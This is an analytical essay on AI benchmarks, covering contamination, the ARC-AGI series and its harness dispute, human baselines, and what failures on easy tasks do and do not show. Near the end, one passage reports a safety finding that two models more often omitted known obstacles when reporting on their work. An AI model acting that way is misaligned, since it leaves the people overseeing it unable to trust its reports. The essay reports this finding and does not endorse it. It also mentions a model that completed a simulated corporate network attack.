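Suppose a model fails the mug question, somebody posts the picture with its answer, and a model released a year later gets it right. The new model may be better at seeing and counting in general. Its developers may have trained it on many questions about objects that lack some feature. Or the question and answer may have entered its training data, and the model learned only that the answer is 4. Researchers call the presence of test questions in training data contamination.

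The reply is the same in all three cases, so a tester has to try other tasks to tell them apart.

| What the tester tries | Model improved in general | Developers trained on that kind of task | Answer was in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The published mug question | Right | Right | Right |
| A new picture of mugs | Right | Right | Often wrong |
| Saying which of two crossed ropes lies on top | Right | Often wrong | Often wrong |

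More than one cause can operate at once. A failure can also disappear because the harness changed, even with the same model, as the history of the ARC-AGI tests shows.

### Fresh variants and private tasks

The easiest check is to test the model on a new variant. If a new picture has six mugs without steam and the model still answers 4, it probably learned the answer instead of the skill. If it answers 6, it can't be repeating the old answer, but training on similar pictures could still explain its success. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) recommends controlled variants for the ARC-AGI puzzles because their scores depend on correct final answers and don't measure whether a solver's idea carries over to a changed task.

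A private task set applies the same check to a whole benchmark. If the public and private tasks are equally hard, the difference between a model's two scores estimates how much it gained from having seen the public ones:

gap = accuracy on public tasks − accuracy on private tasks

The ARC Prize Foundation built the second version of its test to make this comparison possible. It has three evaluation sets of 120 tasks, one public and two hidden, with nearly the same human success rate. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-2* says scores on the three sets should be within 1 percentage point of each other unless a solver has overfitted, meaning it has learned features of particular tasks instead of the general skill. But with so few tasks per set, luck can produce much larger differences. A model with a true accuracy of 60% on two of the sets would get scores that differ by up to about 12 points in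 95% of tests (1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 120) ≈ 0.124).

Private tasks can also leak. To test a commercial model, ARC Prize has to send the tasks to the company's servers, so it calls these tasks "semi-private". Scores reveal some information about hidden tasks too. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) estimate in *ARC-AGI-2* that four competitions returned about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks. A team whose score rises after a change learns that the change suits the hidden tasks, and can keep it without knowing why it works.

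Keeping test tasks secret doesn't prevent developers from training on the same kind of task. If the hidden tasks resemble the public ones, a developer can generate a million similar tasks, train on those, and do well on both sets. Closely matching the two sets makes contamination easier to detect, but it also makes this training more effective.

Results are even harder to interpret when the tasks become secret and change in other ways at the same time. Artificial Analysis rebuilt its widely used index of test scores in October 2026 with many secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks. Chinese open models' scores fell by tens of percent overnight, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*. These models may have benefited from training on the old public tasks, or they may just be worse at ambiguous ones.

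### From grid puzzles to games

The ARC-AGI series has private tasks, tests on people and three versions, so it offers the best long record of how published failures disappear.

François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1 in 2019. Each task shows usually two to five pairs of grids, with cells in up to ten colours. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by making every object fall to the bottom. The test-taker has to work out the rule and draw the result for a new grid. The puzzles need no language or facts, only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as counting, symmetry and the idea that objects persist. Every task has its own rule, which was supposed to make preparation useless.

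ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept the format but combined several rules in a task. In one example, coloured rectangles with holes serve as a key, and every other shape takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. The designers removed tasks that programs had solved by brute force (trying huge numbers of possible rules). They also tested candidate tasks on people to keep the new version feasible for the general public.

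ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 turn-based games on a 64 × 64 grid. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but isn't told what the keys do or how to win. A model is told only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to reply. One public game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols, and the player has to discover how they behave.

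The designers set several rules to keep the games easy to learn. According to the foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a game can't use letters, numbers, recognisable pictures or conventions such as green for "go". The first level is an easy tutorial, later levels build on it, and people should be able to finish within about 20 minutes. Only 25 games are public. The other 110 are harder and were designed to differ from the public ones, so that training on similar games would be less useful.

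The scoring also changed. For each level that a model completes, ARC Prize compares the model's number of actions, a, with a human baseline, h:

level score = (h / a)²

The baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed that level. A model that needs twice as many actions scores 25%. One that needs ten times as many would score 1%, but the official test stops a model at five times the baseline, so a completed level earns at least 4%. A model that beats the baseline can earn slightly more than 100% on a level, and later levels count for more.

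An ARC-AGI-3 score therefore differs from the share of games a model wins. In a game with six levels, the first level counts for only 1/21 of that game's score. A model could score 0.5% overall by matching the baseline player's efficiency on the first level of about one in ten such games and completing no other levels.

### How the scores rose

The table gives scores on hidden tasks. All the ARC-AGI-3 scores are from the official harness that ARC Prize now calls Standard.

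| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Competition winner | 20% |
| | Early 2024 | Best system | About 34% |
| | Late 2024 | o3 preview | 88% |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 (medium effort) | 3.0% |
| | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 52.9% |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% |
| | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
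| | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

It took more than five years after release for a system to score above 85% on ARC-AGI-1, and at most 16 months on ARC-AGI-2. Six months after ARC-AGI-3 was released, Astra scored 99.9% on it with a different harness. The o3 preview scored 88% on ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated cost of $20,000 per task, and the version of o3 that OpenAI later released scored 53% at medium effort.

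The best reported launch score on ARC-AGI-3 has changed slightly. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. ARC Prize's revised paper lists Claude Opus 4.6 first, at 0.50%.

Models that had done well on one version of ARC-AGI scored lower on the next. The released o3 fell from 53% on ARC-AGI-1 to 3% on ARC-AGI-2. Alberto notes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 90% on both of those tests but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The skills that models used on the older tests evidently didn't fully carry over, though part of the drop to 7.8% came from the harness and the new scoring.

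### The dispute over the harness

To play an ARC-AGI-3 game, a model has to remember what it has found out. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and kept only its visible replies. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again on each turn from its moves and brief notes.

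OpenAI objected in July 2026. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* describes turning on two settings that the company also uses in ChatGPT. One keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn. The other, compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much output.

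The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this 38.3% with the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 scored on the official leaderboard. But OpenAI used the public games, and the leaderboard uses hidden ones that are harder. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones, so OpenAI's result doesn't show which model was better.

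ARC Prize had a good reason for its strict rule. In early tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game with a harness that researchers at Duke University had built, and 0% without it. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The harness contained human knowledge about particular games, and that knowledge didn't transfer. A harness can even get a perfect score on the public games without any intelligence, and ARC Prize released one that does so by replaying people's moves.

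OpenAI's settings are different because they contain nothing about the games. Chollet accepted this distinction in his reply, which The Decoder reports. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize ran it both ways on the semi-private games. The Standard harness carries forward the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and compacts long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

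| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did twice as well on the Standard harness with no reasoning as with low reasoning. One possible explanation is that a model without hidden reasoning reasons in its visible reply, which this harness preserves. The effort setting made little difference with the Provider Adapter. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

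Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison, and gives 62.7% and 7.8% as the fair one. That is still a large improvement in two months.

The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, because they all play under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter score seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because ARC Prize's participants could remember their thoughts from one move to the next, although they had no scratch pad. The high score is strong evidence that Astra could learn these games, and the lower one shows that it doesn't always write down what it needs to remember.

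Results since October give little reason to doubt that. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with one harness but not with another. Strands Agents, which makes software for AI agents, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands harness, but the company is reporting on its own product.

Systems that have to run without a network connection are far behind. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) reports a score of 16.53 for its system in the official ARC-AGI-3 competition. This score isn't comparable with Astra's, because the competition uses different hidden games, sets a nine-hour limit, and doesn't let entrants call a frontier model over the internet. But it suggests that small systems built for the format can't yet beat the games the way they beat some of the older puzzles.

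### What "humans solve 100%" means

ARC Prize's leaderboard lists people at 100% on ARC-AGI-2, but several lower figures are also in circulation.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 100% | Share of tasks that at least two people solved |
| 75% | Average success when results are grouped by task |
| 66% | Share of attempted test grids that people got right |
| 62% | The same share for all candidates, including many that the designers dropped |
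| 60% | Average human score announced at launch |
| 53% or less | Estimated success on the 120 semi-private tasks |

Chollet and colleagues report the 62%, 66% and 75% figures. Epoch AI repeats the 60% figure, along with the rule that at least two people must solve each task. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* derives the lowest figure from a chart in the technical paper. An average of about 4.8 people solved each semi-private task, and ARC Prize says that nine or ten usually tried it, so the success rate is 48% to 53%. The post suggests that easy tasks from the public training set raise the 75% figure.

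The estimate of about 53% is the most relevant one to compare with the models' scores because it covers the same tasks, but it is rough. Chollet and colleagues say that between two and ten people attempted each task. If the average for the semi-private set was eight, the success rate would be 60%, the same as the launch figure. By either figure, GPT-5.2 was close to the average person in late 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 92.5% is far above the average person's.

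People might have done better if they had tried harder. They had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each task they solved, so they could earn more by skipping hard tasks. Looking at a task for more than five seconds counted as an attempt, so skipping it after that could count as a failure.

Another question in the forum post is whether some tasks have several equally good answers, which would hold down everyone's score. The later scores above 90% make widespread ambiguity unlikely, although a model trained on many such puzzles might learn which answer the designers prefer.

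The "100%" for ARC-AGI-3 also means that at least two people solved each game. ARC Prize usually tested a game on about ten members of the public, who had one attempt each and no instructions, and kept it only if two or more completed every level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people completed 145 of 342 plays of the 25 public games, or 42%. Giving each game equal weight raises the average to 45%. On 15 of the 25 games, most players failed. All ten players completed one game, r11l, but only 2 of 14 completed bp35.

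These are the easier games, so success on the hidden ones may well be lower. Alberto's statement that humans "reliably score >90%" doesn't fit these data. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% under the official scoring system on the public games, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3%.

ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. That baseline describes the typical player who completed the level, so Astra's lead over the average person is larger than the figure suggests.

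| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical time | About 30 seconds per task | 2.3 minutes per test grid (median) | 7.4 minutes per game (median) |
| Average success | 64% (public evaluation tasks) | About 53% (semi-private tasks) | 42% (public games) |
| People tested | 1,729 online workers | 407 in person | 486 in person |

The 64% comes from an independent study that the forum post cites. The two people who first tested ARC-AGI-1's private tasks scored 97% and 98%, but nobody has published enough about them to say whether they were typical. The times are also uncertain, since the ARC-AGI-3 paper gives an average of 5 minutes for an ARC-AGI-2 task, nearly double the 2.7 minutes that Chollet and colleagues report. The groups and methods differ too much for the table to measure the change exactly, but each version took people longer than the last, and the average person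 probably failed more of it.

The series therefore drifted, even though its designers worked hard to avoid requiring obscure knowledge and tested every evaluation task on people. None of the three versions meets a standard of 90% human success within one minute. An individual game such as r11l may still be easy for nearly everybody, given enough time.

*ARCANA* (2026), a test of analogies between grids, has the same gap between a group and its members as ARC-AGI. In one set of results, the undergraduates averaged 69%, but 96% of the tasks were solved by at least two of them. In another set, the figures were 58% and 93.5%.

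### Real progress or preparation for the format

Each version in the series may have exposed something that models couldn't do and later models learned to do, or developers may have found methods that suited each format.

The ARC-AGI-3 paper argues that the rise in ARC-AGI-1 scores reflects real progress. From 2019 to 2024, developers made language models enormously larger with little effect on scores. Scores rose sharply when models began to adapt while working on a task, by reasoning at length or by training further on the examples. Models that don't adapt this way still do badly on the puzzles, despite years of public discussion and published answers. If contamination were enough to explain the rise, their scores should have risen too.

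Astra's results on the games provide more direct support. The semi-private games were meant to be unlike the public ones, and Astra completed nearly all of them in fewer moves than successful people needed. It also wrote down each game's rules in a compact notation of its own, recording the positions of objects and the steps of its plan. ARC Prize had expected models to need much more exploration than people even after the models could win, and says it was wrong. In OpenAI's launch post, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, calls the result a "meaningful step change". A launch post is unlikely to include criticism, but ARC Prize reaches the same conclusion in its own analysis.

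The evidence of preparation for the test is strongest for the two older versions of ARC-AGI. In the first competition, in 2020, teams together solved 49% of ARC-AGI-1's private tasks, mostly by brute force. Nearly half the test therefore didn't require the ability it was designed to measure.

A tiny model can do fairly well on ARC-AGI-1. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes training a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. The model learned only from the puzzles, with the test answers hidden, and scored 44% on the public evaluation set, though nobody would credit it with general capability. It scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2, so the second version resisted this method better.

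ARC Prize believes that frontier models have had dense training on ARC-like tasks, whether or not their developers intended it. A developer can have a model invent and solve puzzles, check the answers automatically, train the model on the successful reasoning, and repeat. The foundation cites Gemini 3 Deep Think as evidence. The model's prompt showed the grids as numbers and didn't mention ARC-AGI or say which colour each number stood for. Its reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses. This shows that the model had learned the format well, but not how much that contributed to its score.

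Claude Opus 5 provides the most useful test of the two explanations because it has been run on both ARC-AGI-3 and fresh tasks of a similar kind. Anthropic developed the model after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, and it scored nearly four times the previous record. ARC Prize credited better reasoning. Guanghan Ning also ran the model on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it scored 43.4, statistically level with Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3. Its improvement over Opus 4.8 was far smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3.

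Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a Witness puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says this pattern fits training on games of that genre, though the test can't show what data Anthropic used. It also can't rule out other explanations, since its games and scoring differ from those of ARC-AGI-3. Still, the pattern is a reason not to treat all of the jump on ARC-AGI-3 as general improvement.

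Both accounts are probably partly right. Contamination alone can't explain high scores on tasks that stayed hidden, and brute force doesn't explain Astra's small number of moves. But Astra came out after the format was public, so it could have been trained on thousands of invented games even though the test games were hidden. A good score on someone else's private set of games, with different controls and rules, would be better evidence of general improvement than another point or two on ARC-AGI-3.

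Some critics also object to the original contrast between people and models. The forum user momom2 calls "100% human-solvable, <1% AI solved" the product of a metric that guarantees people a high score and penalizes models for any inefficiency. This criticism of the headline is largely right, because the human figure counts games that at least two people completed, while the AI figure averages squared efficiency. A fair comparison would use the same measure for both, as OpenAI's estimate of 48% for people does. The critic also says that the metric hides superhuman performance. Although the score is capped, ARC Prize could still use the uncapped action counts to show that Astra was more efficient than successful players.

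ARC Prize describes its test series as a moving measure of the gap between AI and people, with a new version each time models close the old gap. It has never claimed that beating one of the tests would prove AGI. After Astra's result, it wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop said the evidence for AGI was lacking. The foundation points out that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

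For the next version, it is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself. Most people can't easily do either, so such a test could usefully measure AI progress without providing tasks that average people find easy.

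## What a failure shows about general capability, and what a fruitless search shows

A single well-tested failure refutes the claim that a model can do everything an average person can, however well the model does on other tasks. For example, the claim is false if nearly everyone in a proper human baseline can tell which of two crossed ropes lies on top, but the model gets this wrong in nearly all runs and variants at high reasoning effort.

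Most failures of the newest models are weaker evidence than this, because the model gets the task right on most runs. They show only that the model doesn't always get such tasks right. People don't either, since the raters on Humanity's First Exam averaged 90.8%.

### What one failure doesn't show

A failure doesn't show that the model is weak overall. Suppose one model does better than the average person on 999 of 1,000 everyday tasks and fails the last one, while another does worse on 400 of them. Neither model matches the average person on every task, so we can't tell from a single failure which kind of model we have.

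Whether a failure also shows that a model doesn't understand what it is talking about depends on what "understand" means. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text can't, even in principle, learn meaning. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, finds this convincing if "meaning" is the relation between language and the outside world. But he points out that the argument doesn't predict how well a model will do on tasks that involve only language. By this definition, a translation program could build a detailed model of the world from text, use it to interpret every sentence, and still have no access to meaning. Whether a model's answers are right or wrong is therefore not evidence about whether it has learned meaning in this sense.

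If understanding an idea means applying it correctly in new situations, tests can provide evidence of whether a model understands it. A model that misjudges which of two crossed ropes is on top in photographs, drawings and diagrams probably doesn't understand the idea of one rope lying over another, at least in pictures. These failures don't show what else it understands.

A failure also doesn't show that the next model will fail. In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang automatically altered passages in a reading test called SQuAD in ways that fooled many of the leading systems but not people. The best system they studied scored 81 on the original test and 39 on the harder of two altered versions. XLNet, a model from 2019, scored 89 and 69 on the same two tests. Bowman found that researchers kept citing the 2017 result as a fact about current systems, without saying which models had failed.

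He also randomly sampled ten papers analysing language models from a 2021 conference. None studied a model from after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, which came out in 2018. Newer models could behave very differently. On one set of Winograd schemas, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the later model DeBERTa scored 96%. Bowman adds that reports of failure go out of date faster than reports of success because developers try to repeat a model's successes in the next model and get rid of its failures.

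### Why chosen failures can't give a failure rate

You can't calculate a failure rate from a collection of failures unless the writer also reports how many tasks they tried. Even then, the rate applies only to tasks the writer thought of, which may be nothing like the tasks people give the model.

Bowman points out that as long as a model makes any mistakes, someone can collect them into a test on which it scores zero. The same is possible for a person, because many language questions call for judgement and even a perfectly careful reader will sometimes disagree with the majority. That reader would score 0% on a test made up of only the questions where they disagree. Bowman concludes that absolute scores on such tests are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities".

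Comparing a new model with the old one on the same collection is also misleading. Suppose two equally capable models each fail 20% of tasks, and their failures are unrelated. On a collection of the first model's failures, the first scores 0% and the second scores 80%. Real models share many weaknesses, so the difference will usually be smaller. Humanity's Last Exam rejected questions that models could answer, and the University of Sydney attributes the low early scores to this. Live Science reports that Gemini 3 later scored 48.4%. Models improved a great deal in that time, but part of any rise from such a low start would have happened without improvement.

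Faisal writes that the best model on Humanity's First Exam "fails nearly 8% of the time", but that figure comes from a score that requires 16 correct answers in a row. GPT-6.2 Astra got 2.2% of single answers wrong. Even that isn't its error rate on everyday questions, because the designers kept only tasks that at least one model had failed. Measuring the everyday rate would require checking the model's answers to a random sample of questions that people really ask.

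### Human illusions and biases

People have systematic weaknesses too. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads on one point outwards and those on the other point inwards. Many people also get this puzzle wrong: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so how much is the ball? They tend to say 10 cents, but the right answer is 5. Nobody concludes from these mistakes that people can't see or subtract. Epoch AI also compares AI failures to human ones, and the comparison is fair to the extent that it shows a capable mind can make simple, predictable mistakes.

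The comparison is less helpful to someone who wants to replace a person with a model. We have long known about human weaknesses and found ways to work around them. Surveyors, for example, measure distances instead of judging them by eye. A workplace has no such precautions against mistakes that its staff never make. The illusion is also a drawing designed to mislead, whereas counting objects in a photograph is ordinary work.

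Mistakes also tend to vary more between people than between copies of a model. In the Rapidata poll, 71.5% of people said to drive to the car wash. If three people chosen at random voted, the majority would be right about 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got this question wrong in all ten of its runs, so taking the majority answer from three runs would hardly help.

Human carelessness is a better comparison for occasional errors. People who overlook a mug when counting still know how to count, and the same may be true of a model that overlooks a mug once in every 40 runs.

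### When a random sample contains no failures

A tester who finds no failures can put a limit on the failure rate, provided that the tasks are a random sample from a defined set. Suppose a company has 40,000 invoices from last year. It draws 300 at random and asks a model for the date on each, and the model gets all 300 right. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n tasks is

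(1 − p)^n

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with this result, the tester sets the chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 invoices and no failures, the limit is 3/300, or 1%. If the true failure rate were above 1%, fewer than 5% of 300-invoice samples would have no failures, which is what "below 1% with 95% confidence" means. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 invoices without a failure. If the model gets one of the 300 wrong, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

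A limit of 1% still allows up to 400 wrong dates among the 40,000 invoices. It applies to the average over all invoices and runs, so it doesn't mean that the model reads 99% of the invoices reliably. If the model made a mistake on 5% of runs for 15% of the invoices and never on the rest, its average failure rate would be 0.75%. The limit does rule out widespread lasting failures, since it means the model gets at most 2% of the invoices wrong on half or more of its runs.

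The calculation assumes that each task provides separate evidence. Suppose the 300 tasks are really 75 families of four close variants, and the model either passes or fails a whole family. The tester then has only 75 pieces of evidence, and the limit is 3/75, or 4%.

The result applies only to the set. If a new supplier puts the date somewhere else on its invoices, the model may get all of them wrong. So the rule of three can't establish that a model can do everything an average person can, because nobody has a list of all those things from which to draw a random sample.

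The limit doesn't protect against an adversary either. Someone who wants the model to fail will look for an invoice with a smudged date or two dates rather than pick one at random, and they need only one of the 400 failures that the limit allows.

### When someone looks for failures and finds none

If someone writes 300 tasks designed to make a model fail and the model solves them all, the rule of three doesn't apply, because the tasks aren't a random sample. The result could still be impressive, because these tasks should be harder for the model than ordinary ones. How impressive it is depends on how good the writer is at finding weaknesses.

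To estimate the writer's skill, someone else can choose ten older models with known weaknesses and see how many of those weaknesses the writer finds. Suppose the writer finds eight, and that before the search we were 90% sure that the new model had a weakness of this kind. After a fruitless search, the probability is

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1) ≈ 64%

If a writer finds only two of the ten known weaknesses, the same calculation gives 88%, so we learn almost nothing from that writer's fruitless search. The 64% is probably too low, because the weaknesses left in a newer model are likely to be harder to find.

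A fruitless search is also more informative when more people take part and have stronger incentives. Google DeepMind's public contest, for example, offers prizes for tasks that models still fail. If many people tried and none produced a valid task, that would be much better evidence than one writer failing to find one in an afternoon. But readers can judge that evidence only if they know how many people took part, how many tasks they tried, and whether they used pictures as well as text, because even hundreds of failed text-only attempts wouldn't be evidence about tasks with images.

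### Missing generality

Researchers disagree about why failures on easy tasks matter. Chollet and Kamradt see them as a sign that models lack general intelligence. Kamradt told Scientific American that he defines intelligence as the ability to learn new things. A program can beat people at chess and Go and still be unable to learn English. Some models pass graduate-level exams, but he calls this "spiky intelligence" because they still can't generalise as people do.

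The best argument for this view is that a developer can prepare a model for any exam whose format is public, so a high score may reflect the preparation. Kamradt says people can pick up a new rule from one or two examples. If models can't do the same with a simple task they weren't prepared for, their exam results don't come from a general ability to learn.

But many easy tasks don't require any learning. In an ARC-AGI puzzle, the test-taker has to learn a rule and then use it, whereas the mug question relies on seeing and counting, which people and models have both practised for years. A miscount may show only that the model sees poorly.

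The gap Kamradt described has also narrowed. He said in the interview that, in his organisation's testing, no AI had completed a single level of the ARC-AGI-3 games. GPT-6 Astra has since completed nearly all of them. If the earlier failures were evidence that models lacked generality, this success is evidence that they have gained some.

Under Kamradt's definition, there is no AGI as long as people can find any problem that humans can do and AI can't. One odd failure with crossed ropes therefore counts as much as a thousand serious ones. His supporters can reply that the single task matters less than how easily people can think of the next one. That is reasonable, but it means researchers should measure the effort needed to find a failure, and few collections include this information.

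### A missing model of the world

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, argues that they lack a reliable model of the world, meaning an internal record of things and their relations that stays correct as events unfold. One of his examples is that a chatbot can recite the rules of chess and still make an illegal move. The car wash question fits his argument well, because anyone who pictures the walk will notice that the car is still at home.

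One objection to Marcus's view is that models often have the knowledge they need. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, corrected itself when Jo asked how the car would get washed. This is compatible with Marcus's view, because a person with a reliable model of the situation wouldn't need the reminder. But his claim is then much closer to saying that models are unreliable, which nobody disputes, and it explains less about why they fail.

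Marcus's account also doesn't fit failures of perception, which make up most of the failures on Humanity's First Exam. A model that misses faint steam over a mug will miscount even if it keeps perfect track of every object it has seen. And GPT-6 Astra's notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games look a lot like the kind of record he says is missing, though only for small games with fixed rules.

A fairer test of Marcus's explanation would describe a room in words, move the objects one sentence at a time, and then ask where everything is. Perception can't cause mistakes on this task. If a model makes many more mistakes as the number of moves increases, while people with pencil and paper don't, the result would support his explanation.

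### Reliability in use

Kelly and colleagues care more about what failures mean for users than about what they reveal about intelligence. They ask whether models fail elementary tasks because they lack the ability or because they use it inconsistently. On their benchmark, the five best models fail mostly because of inconsistency, since they solved every task family at least once. Kelly and colleagues fault the way researchers design tests, because most benchmarks measure the best a model can do on increasingly specialised tasks, which hides how often it fails simple ones.

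On this view, the harm is that users can't tell which jobs to give a model, because it may solve one task and then fail a nearly identical one. The argument is convincing because it doesn't depend on any theory of intelligence. But the size of the problem depends on how often models fail in real use, which can't be estimated from questions chosen for their shock value.

Companies can also add checks, such as running the model three times and comparing the answers. This works well for random slips but poorly for mistakes the model makes repeatedly, and urgent work may not leave time for it.

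Epoch AI suspects that models will catch such slips in longer work, but it still thinks easy tests are useful for countering the strongest claims that AI is infallible.

*Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides a little evidence against that suspicion. The models that miscopied the input to their own code had a chance to detect the mistake but didn't. However, the tasks were short, and the models are no longer the newest.

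Catching a mistake also helps the user only if the model fixes or reports it. OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that these two models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work.

### Underclaiming

Bowman worries that stressing failures leads people to underrate models. He uses the term "underclaiming" for any claim that implies the best current systems are significantly less capable than they are.

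One of his arguments is that critics can lose credibility by emphasising a system's limits in the hope of discouraging harmful uses, such as screening job applications with a biased model. A company can see for itself whether the system does what it wants. If critics say that the model understands nothing, and the company finds that it works, managers have little reason to believe the same critics when they correctly point out that it is biased.

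He also argues that governments and researchers need time to prepare for the effects of more capable systems, including dangerous ones, and that they will start too late if they believe today's models are much weaker than they are.

Exaggerating what models can do also causes harm. A hospital that trusts a model too much could hurt patients this week, while the damage from underrating models may take years to appear. Bowman agrees that hype is harmful, and thinks it is probably worst in company publicity and the media. He demands the same quality of evidence for negative claims as for positive ones, which seems right because it reduces both kinds of error. But his examples come from research papers published before ChatGPT, so they don't show how common underclaiming is now.

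He proposes that anyone who describes a model's failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is significantly less capable than the best current ones, and whether someone designed the test to trick that model or a similar one. The headline "AI can't count" leaves out all three. A report that includes them might read: "GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the best models available in December 2026, miscounted the mugs in 5 of 20 runs on a question written to make it fail."

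### Whether easy failures go with other weaknesses

If failures at easy tasks reflect general capability, models that do better on easy tasks should also do better on others. Blind-Spots-Bench provides some evidence that they do. On its text questions, accuracy rises with a model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ten text-only tests, including Humanity's Last Exam and a test of computer tasks. Santelmo and colleagues take this as evidence that their questions measure general reasoning ability rather than a set of unrelated tricks.

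The published scores show a similar relation between text and pictures. For the 22 models that answered both kinds of question, the correlation between the two scores is about 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect positive linear relation. Leaving out the two smallest models, which did badly on both, lowers it only to about 0.85.

Both relations could have a simpler cause. Newer and larger models tend to be better at almost everything, so any two abilities will rise together across a wide range of models, even if neither depends on the other. Similarly, children's shoe sizes and vocabularies both grow with age. To find out whether fixing easy failures improves other abilities, a developer could train one copy of a model on counting and spatial tasks, then compare it with a copy without that training on a very different kind of task.

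Among models of similar capability, success at one kind of task is a poor guide to success at another. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 both scored 70.6% on text, but GPT-5.2 scored 12 points higher with pictures. In the Qwen3.5 family, a model with 122 billion parameters did 10 to 14% worse than one with 35 billion on several types of reasoning. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index at its maximum effort setting but was outside the top five on Humanity's First Exam.

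A low average over many easy tasks is therefore reasonable evidence that a model is less capable in general, but a single failure is very weak evidence, because the strongest models also fail some easy tasks.

### Why easy failures are no assurance of safety

A model that miscounts mugs can still be dangerous. GPT-6.2 Astra had the best score on Humanity's First Exam but got some of its elementary questions wrong. According to the report that thezvi quotes, OpenAI judged that the model meets the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the level above High.

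The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's hardest simulated attack on a company network. The model completed all 12 of its runs, Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. With so few runs, its failure rate on this test could still be as high as about 22% (the 95% upper confidence bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22).

The test had other limits. Because of a setup error, the model started further inside the network than AISI intended, though without login details. No security team was trying to stop it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI tested the model without the safeguards in the public version. The result still shows a high level of skill in a field where few people have any.

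The result also lends some support to Epoch AI's view of small slips. The median run took about 15 hours, and Mathur reports that the model tested its own hypotheses and adapted when it met unfamiliar problems. If it made careless mistakes, they didn't stop it from finishing. Such recovery is easier in hacking because it's usually obvious when an attempt has failed.

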